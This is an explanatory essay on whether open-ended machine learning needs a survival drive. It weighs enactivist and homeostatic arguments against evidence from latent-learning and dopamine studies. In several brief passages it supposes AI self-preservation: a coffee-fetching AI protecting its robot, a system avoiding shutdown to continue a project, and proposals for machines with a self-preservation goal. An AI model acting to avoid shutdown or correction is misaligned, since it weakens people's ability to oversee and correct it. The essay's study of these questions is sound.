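# Do artificial systems need motivation or a survival drive for open-ended learning?

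## The question and the argument for a survival need

Open-ended learning keeps producing new knowledge or skills with no fixed final task. Children learn this way, and so do scientists as a group. With most machine-learning systems, an engineer instead decides beforehand what the system has to get better at, and the learning ends when the results are good enough. Artificial intelligence researchers have long wanted machines that keep learning by themselves, but they disagree about what such a machine would need. Some hold that it needs its own motivation, based on a stake in its own survival. Others answer that learning needs only data and a training signal, and that drives matter for a particular kind of agency.

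*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the ambition to build open-ended learning machines to a 1969 text by Reader, who argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks and that a machine must also be open-ended to be comparable. Researchers in artificial life, who simulate evolution on computers, later ran into the problem when their simulated populations kept settling into fixed points or cycles, while natural evolution goes on producing new forms. They mostly tried to solve it by changing the environment. Developmental roboticists, who from about 2000 tried to build robots that would learn somewhat as infants do, asked what the learner itself must contain, and a survival need is one proposed answer.

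### Training objectives, rewards and drives

A spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. A training procedure adjusts the filter until its guesses rarely disagree with the labels. The amount of disagreement is the filter's *training objective*, the quantity a training procedure uses to adjust a system. The filter need not represent that quantity, let alone want it to fall. When the procedure stops, the filter goes on sorting mail, and nothing in it leads it to seek more training. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same observation about supervised learning in general, which is learning from examples that people have labelled. The labels determine what is correct, so the system neither evaluates its own performance nor has its own standards.

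As its energy reserves fall, a hungry rat in a maze runs, sniffs and searches, and it stops after it has eaten. Hunger is a *drive*, an internal state that pushes a system to act until the state changes. A drive in this sense does not require much of a mind. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the neuroscientist Suri gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and more readily crosses an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Few people would say the worm feels motivated, and Suri concludes that machines could also have motivation without the feeling.

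Hunger is part of *homeostasis*, the regulation that keeps internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the range in which a system can go on functioning. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) gives the example of a cold night. A drop in body temperature feels bad, and putting on a sweater feels good because it moves the temperature back towards normal. On this account, good and bad depend on whether a regulated variable is moving towards or away from its normal value.

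In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to how they turn out. The rough counterpart of the rat's food is the *reward*, a number that indicates to the program how good an outcome was. A reinforcement learner is closer to the rat than a spam filter is because, as *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* concedes, it is evaluated in the course of its own activity. But a designer usually writes the rule that issues the reward. A reward also does not amount to a drive, because a program that earns points in a video game may contain nothing that builds up, as hunger does, when it goes without them.

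A person who decides at forty to learn the cello is not driven by hunger or by anyone's instructions. She picks the pieces, notices that her intonation is poor, spends a month on scales and gives up a sonata that bores her. She shows *self-directed agency*, which means setting one's own goals and acting on them without being asked. She may keep at it partly because she is getting better. Engineers imitate this motive with *intrinsic motivation*, a reward computed from the learner's own knowledge or skill (for example, from its surprise or learning progress) rather than from an outside task.

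Each of these learners learned something, but different things drove their learning, and removing the drive has different effects. Without the training procedure, the filter still works but learns nothing more. Without hunger, the rat may sit still, and experiments would have to show whether it also stops learning. If the cellist loses interest, the practice stops, but the skill remains for a long time.

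A *survival drive* is narrower than any of this, because its object is the system's own continued existence, valued for itself. Even hunger does not quite fit. It keeps a rat alive by making it look for food, but the rat needs no conception of staying alive. Writers on the subject often move from bodily needs to a concern with survival without acknowledging the step.

*Instrumental self-preservation* can look like a survival drive from the outside. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI keeps the robot out of the way of trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. It does this to achieve another goal, not out of a survival instinct, so self-protection alone doesn't show that a machine has a survival drive.

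A *selection pressure*, finally, works outside the individual and determines which variants persist or get copied. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that selection can produce behavior that prolongs survival even when no individual aims to survive. In its simulation, a small controller steers a bacterium-like body around a virtual dish for a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When the controller expires, a mutated copy of one of the controllers still alive takes over the same body. Controllers receive no information about their remaining time and no reward for reaching food. In one version, where a twenty-parameter controller had to use its local senses to stay near moving food, the share of time spent in the feeding region rose from 3.4% to between 68.4% and 85.6%.

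Shkolnikov grants that differential persistence acts as a fitness criterion on the population, and claims only that the active controller does not have persistence as a goal. He calls the outcome an adaptive drive, but he uses "drive" for any influence that determines whether behaviour continues, stops or changes. A stricter definition requires an internal state that keeps pushing behaviour until that state changes. By that definition, these controllers hardly have a survival drive, even though survival shaped what they do, because they are linear mappings from sensor readings to movement.

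### Two definitions of open-endedness

It is hard to say when a system is "learning without end". Sigaud and colleagues noticed that earlier writers had included many properties in the notion, among them autonomy, intrinsic motivation and the ability to form abstractions, and they wanted to isolate the one element specific to open-endedness. Their definition concerns a process that generates tokens over time, where a token can be almost anything, such as a behaviour, a goal or a reward function. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time *t*, there is a later time *t′* at which it generates a token that is new from the observer's perspective. The number of distinct tokens therefore grows without limit.

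The definition is deliberately weak. Sigaud and colleagues note that a learner whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on for ever would satisfy it for an undemanding observer. They suggest either having the observer insist on tokens that are interestingly new or requiring the process to generate new *kinds* of goal, not just more goals of one kind. The definition does exclude a learner that switches for ever among a finite set of behaviours, because such a learner eventually produces nothing new.

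Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also define open-endedness relative to an observer, and they make the observer into something that learns. The observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*, and E for the average over chance. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

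- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, some still later *T′* is harder to predict from what the observer knew at *t*, so that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: seeing more of the history always helps, so that for any *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The example of a television shows why they require both novelty and learnability. If the television displays uniform random noise, then once an observer has learned the statistics of the noise, no later picture is harder to predict than any other, and novelty is gone. If someone keeps switching it to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch brings something unexpected, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails.

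The two definitions disagree on such cases. An observer who compares pictures dot by dot will keep finding new tokens in static forever, so static meets Sigaud and colleagues' basic definition. The counting learner meets it too, but fails the other definition once the observer has worked out the rule and the next number is no longer a surprise. The definitions also treat time differently. Sigaud and colleagues require an infinite horizon, though they allow that in practice agents have finite lives. Hughes and colleagues let a system be open-ended up to some horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the network.

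Neither definition mentions motives, needs or survival, so whether open-ended learning requires a survival drive is a question of fact that the definitions cannot settle. Hughes and colleagues recall an earlier proposal by Soros and Stanley for open-ended evolution that did include something like survival, a minimal criterion that individuals have to meet before they can reproduce. Hughes and colleagues replaced this with the more general demand for learnability.

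Hughes and colleagues' own examples somewhat weaken the survival claim. They count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go largely by playing against itself, as open-ended because its successive strategies kept surprising expert players who had studied the previous ones. Nothing was at stake for AlphaGo beyond a signal for winning and losing. A defender of the survival claim can fairly reply that winning at Go is a fixed task, and Hughes and colleagues agree that the program's abilities were narrow.

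They judged in 2024 that foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, were not open-ended, reasoning that a fixed set of training data must eventually stop surprising anyone able to model it. They acknowledge that retraining on new data weakens this argument. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses essentially the same definition and places language models with added memory, and agents that modify themselves, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems.

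### The argument in steps

Writers who think a learner needs a stake in its own survival rarely set out their reasoning step by step. The argument below is a reconstruction that no single author states in this form.

1. A learner without a fixed task has to choose what to learn next.
2. It can choose only if outcomes matter to it, which means that some are better for it than others.
3. Only a system's own continued existence can make outcomes matter to it without a designer's say-so.
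4. So a learner without a fixed task needs a stake in its own continued existence.

The steps do not quite establish the conclusion. If a designer rewards a program for learning progress, some outcomes are better than others by the program's own measure, and it can choose among them. To exclude this case, the argument must also assume that a standard supplied by a designer does not count. Having a stake in survival also differs from having a drive to survive. A candle flame goes out if it stops drawing in wax and air, so its continuation depends on what it does, but no state inside it drives it to look for wax. An advocate has to explain why a learner needs a survival drive as well as the risk of ceasing to exist.

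### Who argues for it

The most developed version of this argument comes from enactivism, a tradition in philosophy and cognitive science that treats mind as something living systems do as part of keeping themselves going. Its central idea is autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes the membrane and molecules it is made of, and it falls apart if it stops. The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist, and so has a concern for its own being that a machine governed by feedback lacks. *OpenLife* (2026) traces the later development of these ideas through the biologists Maturana and Varela to Ezequiel Di Paolo and others, who added that the activity of such a system is good or bad relative to its own continued existence.

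This leads to the premise that only a precarious system, one that would cease to exist without its own activity, has a point of view. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the householder chose that temperature, and the thermostat would continue to exist just as well at 5 degrees. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium will disintegrate without it, so no one has to assign sugar a value. An enactivist can therefore argue that a curiosity reward is not enough, because the program would persist just as well if the reward's sign were reversed.

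Enactivists disagree over how literally to take the requirement. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong position, which ties autonomy to metabolism and so excludes all current machines, from more moderate ones, on which it may be enough for a machine to regulate its own viability. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, leaves room for a still looser position. He bases the identity of a cognitive system on operational closure, which means roughly that the processes composing the system depend on and sustain one another, and he asks whether habits might be autonomous identities of a higher order than the organism. If they are, playing the cello could matter because it is part of a way of life that sustains itself by being lived, and the link with bodily survival would be much weaker.

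The neuroscientists Man and Damasio reach a similar view by starting from the body. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that people commonly describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals. They propose machines with a meta-goal of self-preservation and a process resembling homeostasis, which might give the machines a source of motivation and a way to judge their own behaviour. The machines would need to be vulnerable, so Man and Damasio are interested in soft materials that can be cut and can register the cut. In passages quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suspect that a robot concerned with its own survival might solve new challenges creatively, and that its goals would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". They also regard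 high-level cognition as an outgrowth of resources that first served homeostasis.

That last claim is about how thinking began. Thinking could have begun as a way to stay alive and still work without that need, much as feathers probably had another function before they served flight. Kelkar is more cautious. He names mortality as one of the fundamental forces behind human creativity and industriousness, but says only that it is unclear whether artificial agents would attain these without a meta-objective of self-preservation.

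*AGI Needs Hunger*, on the website of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, makes the boldest recent case for a survival need. According to its abstract, current systems remain "fundamentally unmotivated" because they optimise objectives set from outside, with no pressure to persist, adapt or care. On this view, they lack the metabolic scarcity that all biological intelligence shares, in which an animal has to keep acting to stay alive and its thinking is inseparable from the regulation of its energy. The paper concludes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, will require "artificial hunger", an internal energy need that generates real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness.

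The three effects differ greatly in how testable they are. Researchers can observe whether a system picks its own problems, but that would not settle whether it is conscious, for which there is no agreed test. The abstract mentions falsifiable predictions but gives none, so it identifies no result that would count against the thesis.

An informal version of the argument is that a chatbot's only motive is the prompt, because it does nothing until someone types one. On this view, giving it other motives would mean putting it where it has to survive, limiting what it can do so that it must set priorities, and letting it learn which signals are good or bad for it. Engineers have built agents with bodily needs, and *Metabolic Self-Organization* extends the idea to a small language model that uses up some of a finite energy supply with every token it writes. WWIN's *Call for Extended Abstracts*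 (2026), for a workshop in Berlin on 19 October, contrasts externally specified rewards with the organism's need to sustain its own viability.

One can accept the link between survival and mattering without supporting building a survival need into artificial systems. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* agrees that an organism's dependence on its environment makes the environment matter to it, but adds that recreating this dependence artificially may not be feasible and, if it is, may be neither controllable nor advantageous.

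### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the learner must choose what to learn next, but someone or something else could make that choice. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish goals that come from the environment, goals the agent generates, and goals it adopts from a social partner. In POET, a system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, an evolutionary process generates new terrains and pairs each with an agent, so the supply of problems does not depend on any agent's preferences. POET would run out of new problems once an agent had solved every terrain its encoding could express, but that limit comes from the encoding. A more serious objection is that something else now does the choosing, and that an endless supply of problems from outside produces only a good pupil, whereas the cellist is more than that.

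The argument also uses the word "matter" in two senses. Outcomes matter to a learner in the weak sense if it ranks them and acts on the ranking, which almost any search program does. They matter in the strong sense only if things can go well or badly *for* the learner. Outcomes clearly must matter in the weak sense for a learner to choose between them, but the rest of the argument relies on the strong sense. Limited resources may be enough to force a choice without any threat to existence. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes agents that have bounded resources and develop through curiosity, understood as learning progress. Such an agent must select what to attend to because it cannot attend to everything, and its survival plays no part in the selection.

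The premise about survival is the most disputed. Sigaud and colleagues report that Baldassarre holds nearly the opposite view. On his account, hunger and similar motivations monitor the state of the body and help an animal obtain material resources. Intrinsic motivations appeared later in evolution, monitor the information the brain is gaining, and build skills that become useful only afterwards. He therefore argued that only intrinsic motivations could produce open-ended learning machines. This view is attractive because a fed animal has no further reason to look for food, whereas solving one problem often leads to another. A defender of the survival premise can answer that curiosity evolved only because it helped animals survive. That is likely true, but it makes survival the selection pressure behind curiosity, not the goal of a curious animal or machine.

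In a robot with artificial homeostasis, an engineer decides which variables to regulate and within what limits. If a curiosity reward is not the machine's own because an engineer wrote it, then neither, it seems, is a battery threshold that an engineer set. Strong enactivists accept this and conclude that only a machine that really produces and maintains itself would have motivation of its own. Man and Damasio need an intermediate position, in which the engineer makes the machine vulnerable and the machine works out the rest. Whether that position works depends on how much behaviour such machines discover that nobody designed, which researchers can measure.

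Kelkar extends homeostasis from temperature and blood sugar to long-term goals, habits and even single thoughts, treating each as a variable that the brain tries to bring to a target. This definition is so wide that every goal-directed learner counts as homeostatic. The claim that learning needs homeostasis then becomes trivially true and gives no reason to think that a machine must have anything to lose.

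### Three readings, and what would refute each

People who say AI "needs a drive" may mean that it needs one to learn at all, to keep learning indefinitely, or to have self-directed agency. Much of the disagreement arises because one side defends one of these claims while the other attacks a different one.

One clear case of learning without a drive refutes the claim that a system needs a drive to learn at all. The spam filter is such a case, unless we deny that it learns. Few of the writers above make this claim about machines, but a version limited to animals is still worth testing. Evolved brains may learn nothing unless some need is active. If an animal explored with no relevant need and later turned out to know its way around, that would be evidence against this version.

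The claim that a system needs a drive to keep learning is harder to refute, since no one can watch a system forever. MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009) gives an early version. It suggests that if machines design cleverer machines, the process might stop without built-in motivation. A very advanced intelligence could reflect that the sun will burn out anyway and spend its remaining time on video games. Improvement would then have reached a fixed point, a state that leads only to itself. But a system can also stall because it has run out of problems, memory or computing power, as AdA did. Testing the claim would therefore require comparing two learners with the same world and the same resources, only one of which has something to lose. The evidence would support the claim if only that learner continued. The claim fails if learners without a survival drive produce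 learnable novelty for at least as long as learners with one. It would also fail in its general form if curiosity alone sustained the process, although the weaker thesis that *some* motivation is necessary could still be true.

The survival argument is strongest for self-directed agency, but that is also where it is easiest to make untestable. If a goal counts as a system's own only when it derives from the system's need to survive, then by definition no machine without that need can have goals of its own. A fair test has to use behaviour, specifically whether the system takes up projects that nobody specified, persists with them through setbacks, and drops them for reasons that arise in the work. A system that did all this without a survival drive would refute the claim, even if it avoided being switched off so that it could continue a project, because survival would then be only a means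 to that project. If engineers removed a system's survival drive and it stopped setting goals but kept its other abilities, that would support the claim. An argument against it is Drexler's point, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, that training selects parameters for how well they perform tasks and does not select whole systems under pressure to survive.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proposed experiment to test whether an agent that receives only intrinsic rewards will learn to keep its energy stable. In the simulated world, every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements weaker or less predictable. Food restores energy but brings no reward. The agent might chase prey simply because prey is interesting, so the measurements would include its average energy, the energy level at which it sets off steadily towards prey, and the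 time it takes to recover from its lowest point. If the agent did regulate its energy, self-maintenance would have developed from curiosity, whereas the survival argument expects curiosity to depend on the need for self-maintenance.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes behaving as a curious agent would from valuing curiosity for itself. A system might investigate new things tirelessly because it has calculated that information is useful. Similarly, evidence that a successful learner must act to survive, by maintaining its power supply and keeping itself in repair, would not show that it has to care about surviving.

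## Rats and mice that learned before they had a reason to act

The view that an animal learns nothing unless some need is active was once nearly standard in American psychology. Clark Hull of Yale stated it most exactly in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). When a hungry rat presses a bar and gets food, its hunger falls a little. Hull held that this fall strengthens the connection between seeing the bar and pressing it, making the rat more likely to press next time. He called this strengthening reinforcement. He thought it always came from reducing a drive, such as hunger, or from something the animal had learned to associate with such a reduction, as people do with money.

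Hull wanted psychology to stand beside the physical sciences. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how he explained learning through quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, tied each one to observable events, and aimed to calculate the probability of every response on every trial. Two formulas, slightly simplified, contain the core of the 1943 version:

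*H* = 1 − 10^(−*aN*)

*E* = *H* × *D*

*H* is habit strength, *N* is the number of times reinforcement has followed the response, *a* is a constant that sets the speed of learning, *D* is the strength of the drive, and *E* is the animal's tendency to respond. Because *H* and *D* multiply, the animal needs both to respond. A trained rat that has just eaten has a strong habit but almost no drive, so it stays where it is. A starving rat in an unfamiliar maze has a strong drive but no useful habits.

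Hull's theory therefore already distinguished what an animal has learned from what it does. But habit strength could grow only through reinforcement. If *N* is zero, *H* is 1 − 1, or zero. A rat that never gets a reward should learn nothing, however long it wanders, and should begin as a novice when food finally appears.

### Mazes without food

The main evidence against that prediction was older than Hull's book. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, at the University of California, ran rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. Some found food at the end from the first day, and others only from the third or the seventh day. The rats were hungry and thirsty, and the food was a wet mash that relieved both. While the late-fed rats found no food, they kept entering blind alleys. The day after their first meal in the maze, their errors dropped sharply.

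Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze. It had fourteen T-shaped junctions in a row, each with one turn that led into a blind alley, so a rat that chose at random would make about seven wrong turns on its first run. Each rat made one run a day for 22 days. One group always found food in the end box and another never did. The third found none for ten days, and on the eleventh the experimenters put food in the box before the run.

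The always-fed rats made fewer and fewer errors. The other two groups also improved somewhat without food, but they lagged well behind (Ormrod, 2008). On day 11 the third group still ran like unfed rats because they couldn't know that food was waiting. On day 12 they performed as well as the rats that had eaten in the maze every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod adds that they went on to do slightly better. The never-fed rats showed no such drop in errors.

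The speed of the change implies that the late-fed rats had learned earlier. Suppose that *a* in Hull's formula is 0.03. By day 12 the always-fed rats had eaten in the maze eleven times, which gives a habit strength of about 0.53. The late-fed rats had eaten there once, which gives about 0.07, so they should have run on day 12 as the always-fed rats had run on day 2. That single meal also came at the end of a run full of wrong turns, so it isn't obvious how it could have strengthened only the correct ones. A sudden appetite for the food in the end box might make a rat run faster, but a rat can't avoid blind alleys without information about where they are.

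Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without a food reward and used it only once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to act on it.

Tolman later described the rats' knowledge as a cognitive map, an internal representation of places and how they relate to one another. The maze results don't require a map, since a rat that had stored fourteen separate turns would have done just as well. Another of his experiments seemed to provide more direct support. After rats had learned a roundabout route to food, the experimenters blocked it and offered an array of new paths, and the rats chose the one that led straight to the food. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reports that this result replicates poorly and that there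 is little evidence of shortcutting. This casts doubt on the form the rats' knowledge took, but not on latent learning itself.

### How drive theorists replied

The experimenter lifted the unfed rats out of the maze at the end of each run. Removal is a small reward for a rat that dislikes the maze or has learned that a meal in its home cage will follow. That reward would slowly have made the rats more likely to take the turns that led soonest to the end box, which fits the modest improvement in the unfed groups.

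To explain the leap on day 12, a drive theorist also needs something that holds performance down until the food appears. Hull's later theory added incentive, *K*, which depends on the size of the reward, as another multiplier, so that roughly *E* = *H* × *D* × *K*. Unlike habit strength, incentive can change in a day. Removal from the maze would be a small reward, so *K* would stay low and the rats' growing habits would have little effect on performance until a single meal raised *K*.

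This is a good reply, but it gives up much of what made the original theory interesting. If even being picked up counts as drive reduction, nearly every experience ends in reinforcement and the theory rules out very little. The reply also treats food more as a reason to use knowledge than as a condition for acquiring it, which is close to Tolman's own position. Kenneth Spence, Hull's most prominent ally, eventually went further and proposed that habits of this kind grow through repetition, whether or not a reward follows.

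John Seward's 1949 experiment bears on the removal argument. He let rats spend thirty minutes exploring a maze that had one white arm, one black arm and no food, and he did not remove them when they reached the end of an arm. When he later put food in one of the arms, these rats learned to go there much faster than rats that had never explored the maze. Removal could hardly have taught them which arm was which, since it did not follow a visit to either arm in particular.

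Rats that had already explored a maze might have done better because they were used to it and so less distracted. Haraway and colleagues argued in 1971 that such adaptation was an alternative to latent learning. It could account for some of Seward's result, because his comparison rats were new to the maze. It explains Tolman and Honzik's result less well, because a calm rat would still have to learn the route through fourteen junctions from one meal.

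Tolman and Honzik's rats were hungry throughout, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to show learning without a drive. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* gives labels for the three groups, all beginning with "hungry". The experimenters withheld food from two of the groups, but those rats still needed it. In Hull's terms, *N* was zero or close to it, while *D* was high. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that learning requires *satisfying* a need, but it provides little evidence about a rat with no need at all.

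Other experimenters tried to remove the relevant need. In 1952 Bendig trained well-fed rats to escape from water through a maze that also contained food. He then made them hungry and put them back. Rats with more earlier exposures learned where the food was faster, so they had apparently learned something about the food when they had no use for it. But they still had a need driving them to move, which was to escape the water.

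A strong need can narrow what an animal takes in. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the same rats were later hungry and not thirsty, they kept going to the water side. They had run past the food many times without learning to use it, but if exposure alone were enough, they should have known where it was. Thirst seems to have directed their attention, which is an important role but a more limited one than Hull gave it.

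Replications of Blodgett's work gave mixed results. Reynolds, in 1945, and then Meehl and MacCorquodale failed to get the effect. Both studies had replaced the wet mash with dry food, which does not relieve thirst, and Reynolds had used rats already experienced with mazes. Studies that kept closer to Blodgett's procedure had more success. In a 1951 critical review, Donald Thistlethwaite sorted the experiments into four main designs. From about 1953, researchers mostly stopped asking whether latent learning occurred and began studying the conditions under which it did.

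Textbooks have often claimed more than this. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He lists several persistent errors, including the claims that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories could not explain the results. He is right that the first claim is an error, because it is very hard to show that nothing in a rat's half hour in a maze was rewarding. A much safer claim is that rats learn a good deal about a place before that knowledge gets them any food, and that they don't need to be fed there to learn it.

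### Monkeys that opened latches for nothing

In latent learning, an animal doesn't use what it has learned until it has an outside reason to. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, found that monkeys would learn and use a skill without such a reason. In work published in 1950, he and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of a pin, a hook and a hasp. Opening it led to no food, water or escape, but the monkeys took it apart and got better at it over successive days. When the experimenters later hid food behind the latches, the monkeys did worse, apparently because they went for the food instead of working through the steps in order.

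Hull's theory could not explain this, since opening a latch reduced no bodily need. Harlow responded by proposing a new drive, and one of the papers is titled *Learning motivated by a manipulation drive*. This keeps the form of Hull's explanation but risks making it untestable. If monkeys that fiddle with latches have a manipulation drive, and rats that wander about have an exploration drive, then researchers can invent a drive for anything an animal does without reward, and no observation could count against the theory.

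The proposal becomes more specific if the supposed drive works like hunger, building up when the animal goes without and falling as it gets its fill. Harlow studied whether monkeys eventually tire of a puzzle, but tiring is only half of this pattern, and a monkey might stop because it has learned all there is to learn about three latches. Its motive would then be closer to intrinsic motivation than to hunger. The monkeys' persistence seems to depend on a motive of their own but not on anything they stood to lose, which matters for the argument about survival.

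### Mice without dopamine

In all these experiments the researchers changed what was available to the animals and left their capacity for motivation alone. Later researchers did the reverse. Some nerve cells signal to others with a chemical called dopamine, which is important for movement and the pursuit of rewards. In the 1990s Zhou and Palmiter produced mice that could not make dopamine by deleting the gene for an enzyme needed to make it. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that these mice are normal at birth but gradually move and eat less, and die at about three weeks. They survive if researchers give them L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Restoring dopamine to a tenth of its normal level in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, is enough for normal feeding.

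These mice seem ideal for testing whether an animal can learn without motivation, except that they hardly move. If one fails to learn where the food is in a maze, this may be because it has never been there. Caffeine can get the mice moving without giving them any dopamine, because it blocks receptors for adenosine, another signalling chemical. In earlier work, caffeine had made dopamine-deficient mice eat and had made them hyperactive, though much less so than L-dopa did.

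Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, tested the mutant mice in a T-shaped maze with a food reward. The first experiment checked whether the mutation had left the mice unable to do the task, and mutants given L-dopa performed much like ordinary mice. The second experiment compared mutants given salt water, caffeine or L-dopa. Berridge (2005), in *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine*, explains that the caffeinated mice went through training with no dopamine in their brains. When the researchers gave them L-dopa on a later day, the mice showed that they had learned where the food was.

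The L-dopa played the same role in this experiment as the food on day 11 did in Tolman and Honzik's. The mice received it after training, so it could not have helped them learn during training, but it restored their tendency to go after the food. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

### Liking, wanting and learning

That conclusion relies on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues' division of reward into three parts, which the everyday word "rewarding" combines. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge describe them in *Dissecting components of reward*. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting the reward. *Wanting*, which they also call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on behaviour. *Learning* covers the associations and knowledge an animal uses to predict rewards. Someone who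 has just had a large lunch may know where a good restaurant is and like its food, yet feel no pull towards it. An addict may feel a strong pull towards a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

Researchers judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats, monkeys and human infants stick out their tongues rhythmically at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge meant his early experiment with these reactions to add to the evidence that dopamine produces pleasure, but it did not. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, combined a literature review with new tests on animals that had lost most of their dopamine. The animals still had normal reactions to pleasant tastes and could learn new ones. The researchers concluded that dopamine produces wanting, rather than pleasure or learning about pleasure.

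Extra dopamine should then increase wanting without making anything taste better. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested this in mice that clear dopamine slowly and so have 70% more of it between their nerve cells. The mice wanted a sweet reward more, but their reactions to the taste showed no sign of greater pleasure.

If Berridge is right, Hull combined wanting and learning, which the brain keeps partly separate. An animal that stops wanting things keeps its knowledge but doesn't use it, a pattern that also bears on human apathy. Wanting can still matter for learning in ordinary life, because a mouse that wants nothing will not go anywhere new and will eventually have very little left to learn from.

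### The view that dopamine teaches

Many neuroscientists give dopamine a much larger role in learning. *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction* (2015) reviews their main evidence, which comes from recordings of dopamine cells. Early in training, the cells respond strongly when a reward arrives. As the animal learns that a light or a sound predicts the reward, the response moves to that cue. If the expected reward does not come, the cells fire less than they do at rest. Their activity therefore follows the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

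In its simplest form, the error is δ = *r* − *V*, where *r* is the reward received and *V* is the reward predicted. After each trial, the prediction changes by a fraction α of the error, so the new *V* is *V* + αδ. With a reward of 1, a starting prediction of 0 and α = 0.2, the first error is 1 and raises the prediction to 0.2. The second error is 0.8 and raises it to 0.36. Learning slows as the error shrinks, and stops when the prediction is right. If dopamine carries δ to the rest of the brain, an animal without dopamine lacks the signal that adjusts its predictions.

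Experiments that interfere with dopamine also support this view. Drugs that block dopamine's action can make food and water ineffective as rewards, even at doses that leave an animal's movement largely intact. They also impair an animal's ability to learn to press a lever for food. Wise and Robble (2019) state the strongest form of this view in the heading "Dopamine-Depleted Animals Have Only Unconditioned Reflexes". An unconditioned reflex is a response that needs no learning, such as swallowing food already in the mouth.

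Mice that learned the location of food while they had no dopamine are hard to reconcile with that heading, but some kinds of learning may depend on dopamine more than others. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* cites the maze result as a striking challenge to the view that dopamine acts as a teaching signal. But it also reports that dopamine-deficient mice regained instrumental conditioning (learning that an action such as pressing a lever brings a reward) when researchers restored dopamine signalling to the upper part of the striatum. Perhaps a mouse can learn where food is without dopamine but still needs it to turn a successful action into a reliable habit. The mutants had also grown up with this deficiency, so their brains may have come to rely on other signals more than an ordinary mouse's would.

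Some newer work suggests that dopamine also plays a role in maze learning. In 2023, *Optogenetic activation of the ventral tegmental area-hippocampal pathway facilitates rapid adaptation* reported experiments in which a toxin destroyed dopamine cells in adult mice that had already learned a fixed reward location. The loss changed both their performance and their learning in tasks with fixed and changing locations. Stimulating the pathway from a dopamine-producing area to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, helped mice adapt quickly when the goal moved. These results don't directly contradict Robinson and colleagues, because mice can learn without dopamine and still learn better or faster with it.

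The two roles are also hard to separate in a healthy brain. In *What does dopamine mean?*, Berke accepts that dopamine serves both learning and motivation, and asks how a cell that receives it could distinguish a signal to learn from a signal to move. Dopamine promotes movement within fractions of a second, which conflicts with a common assumption that slow changes in dopamine carry motivation and fast ones carry prediction errors. Berke suggests that local controls at the nerve endings shape the release related to motivation, independently of how the dopamine cells fire. If so, recordings of firing would miss some of that release, and the teaching view and the wanting view could both be largely correct.

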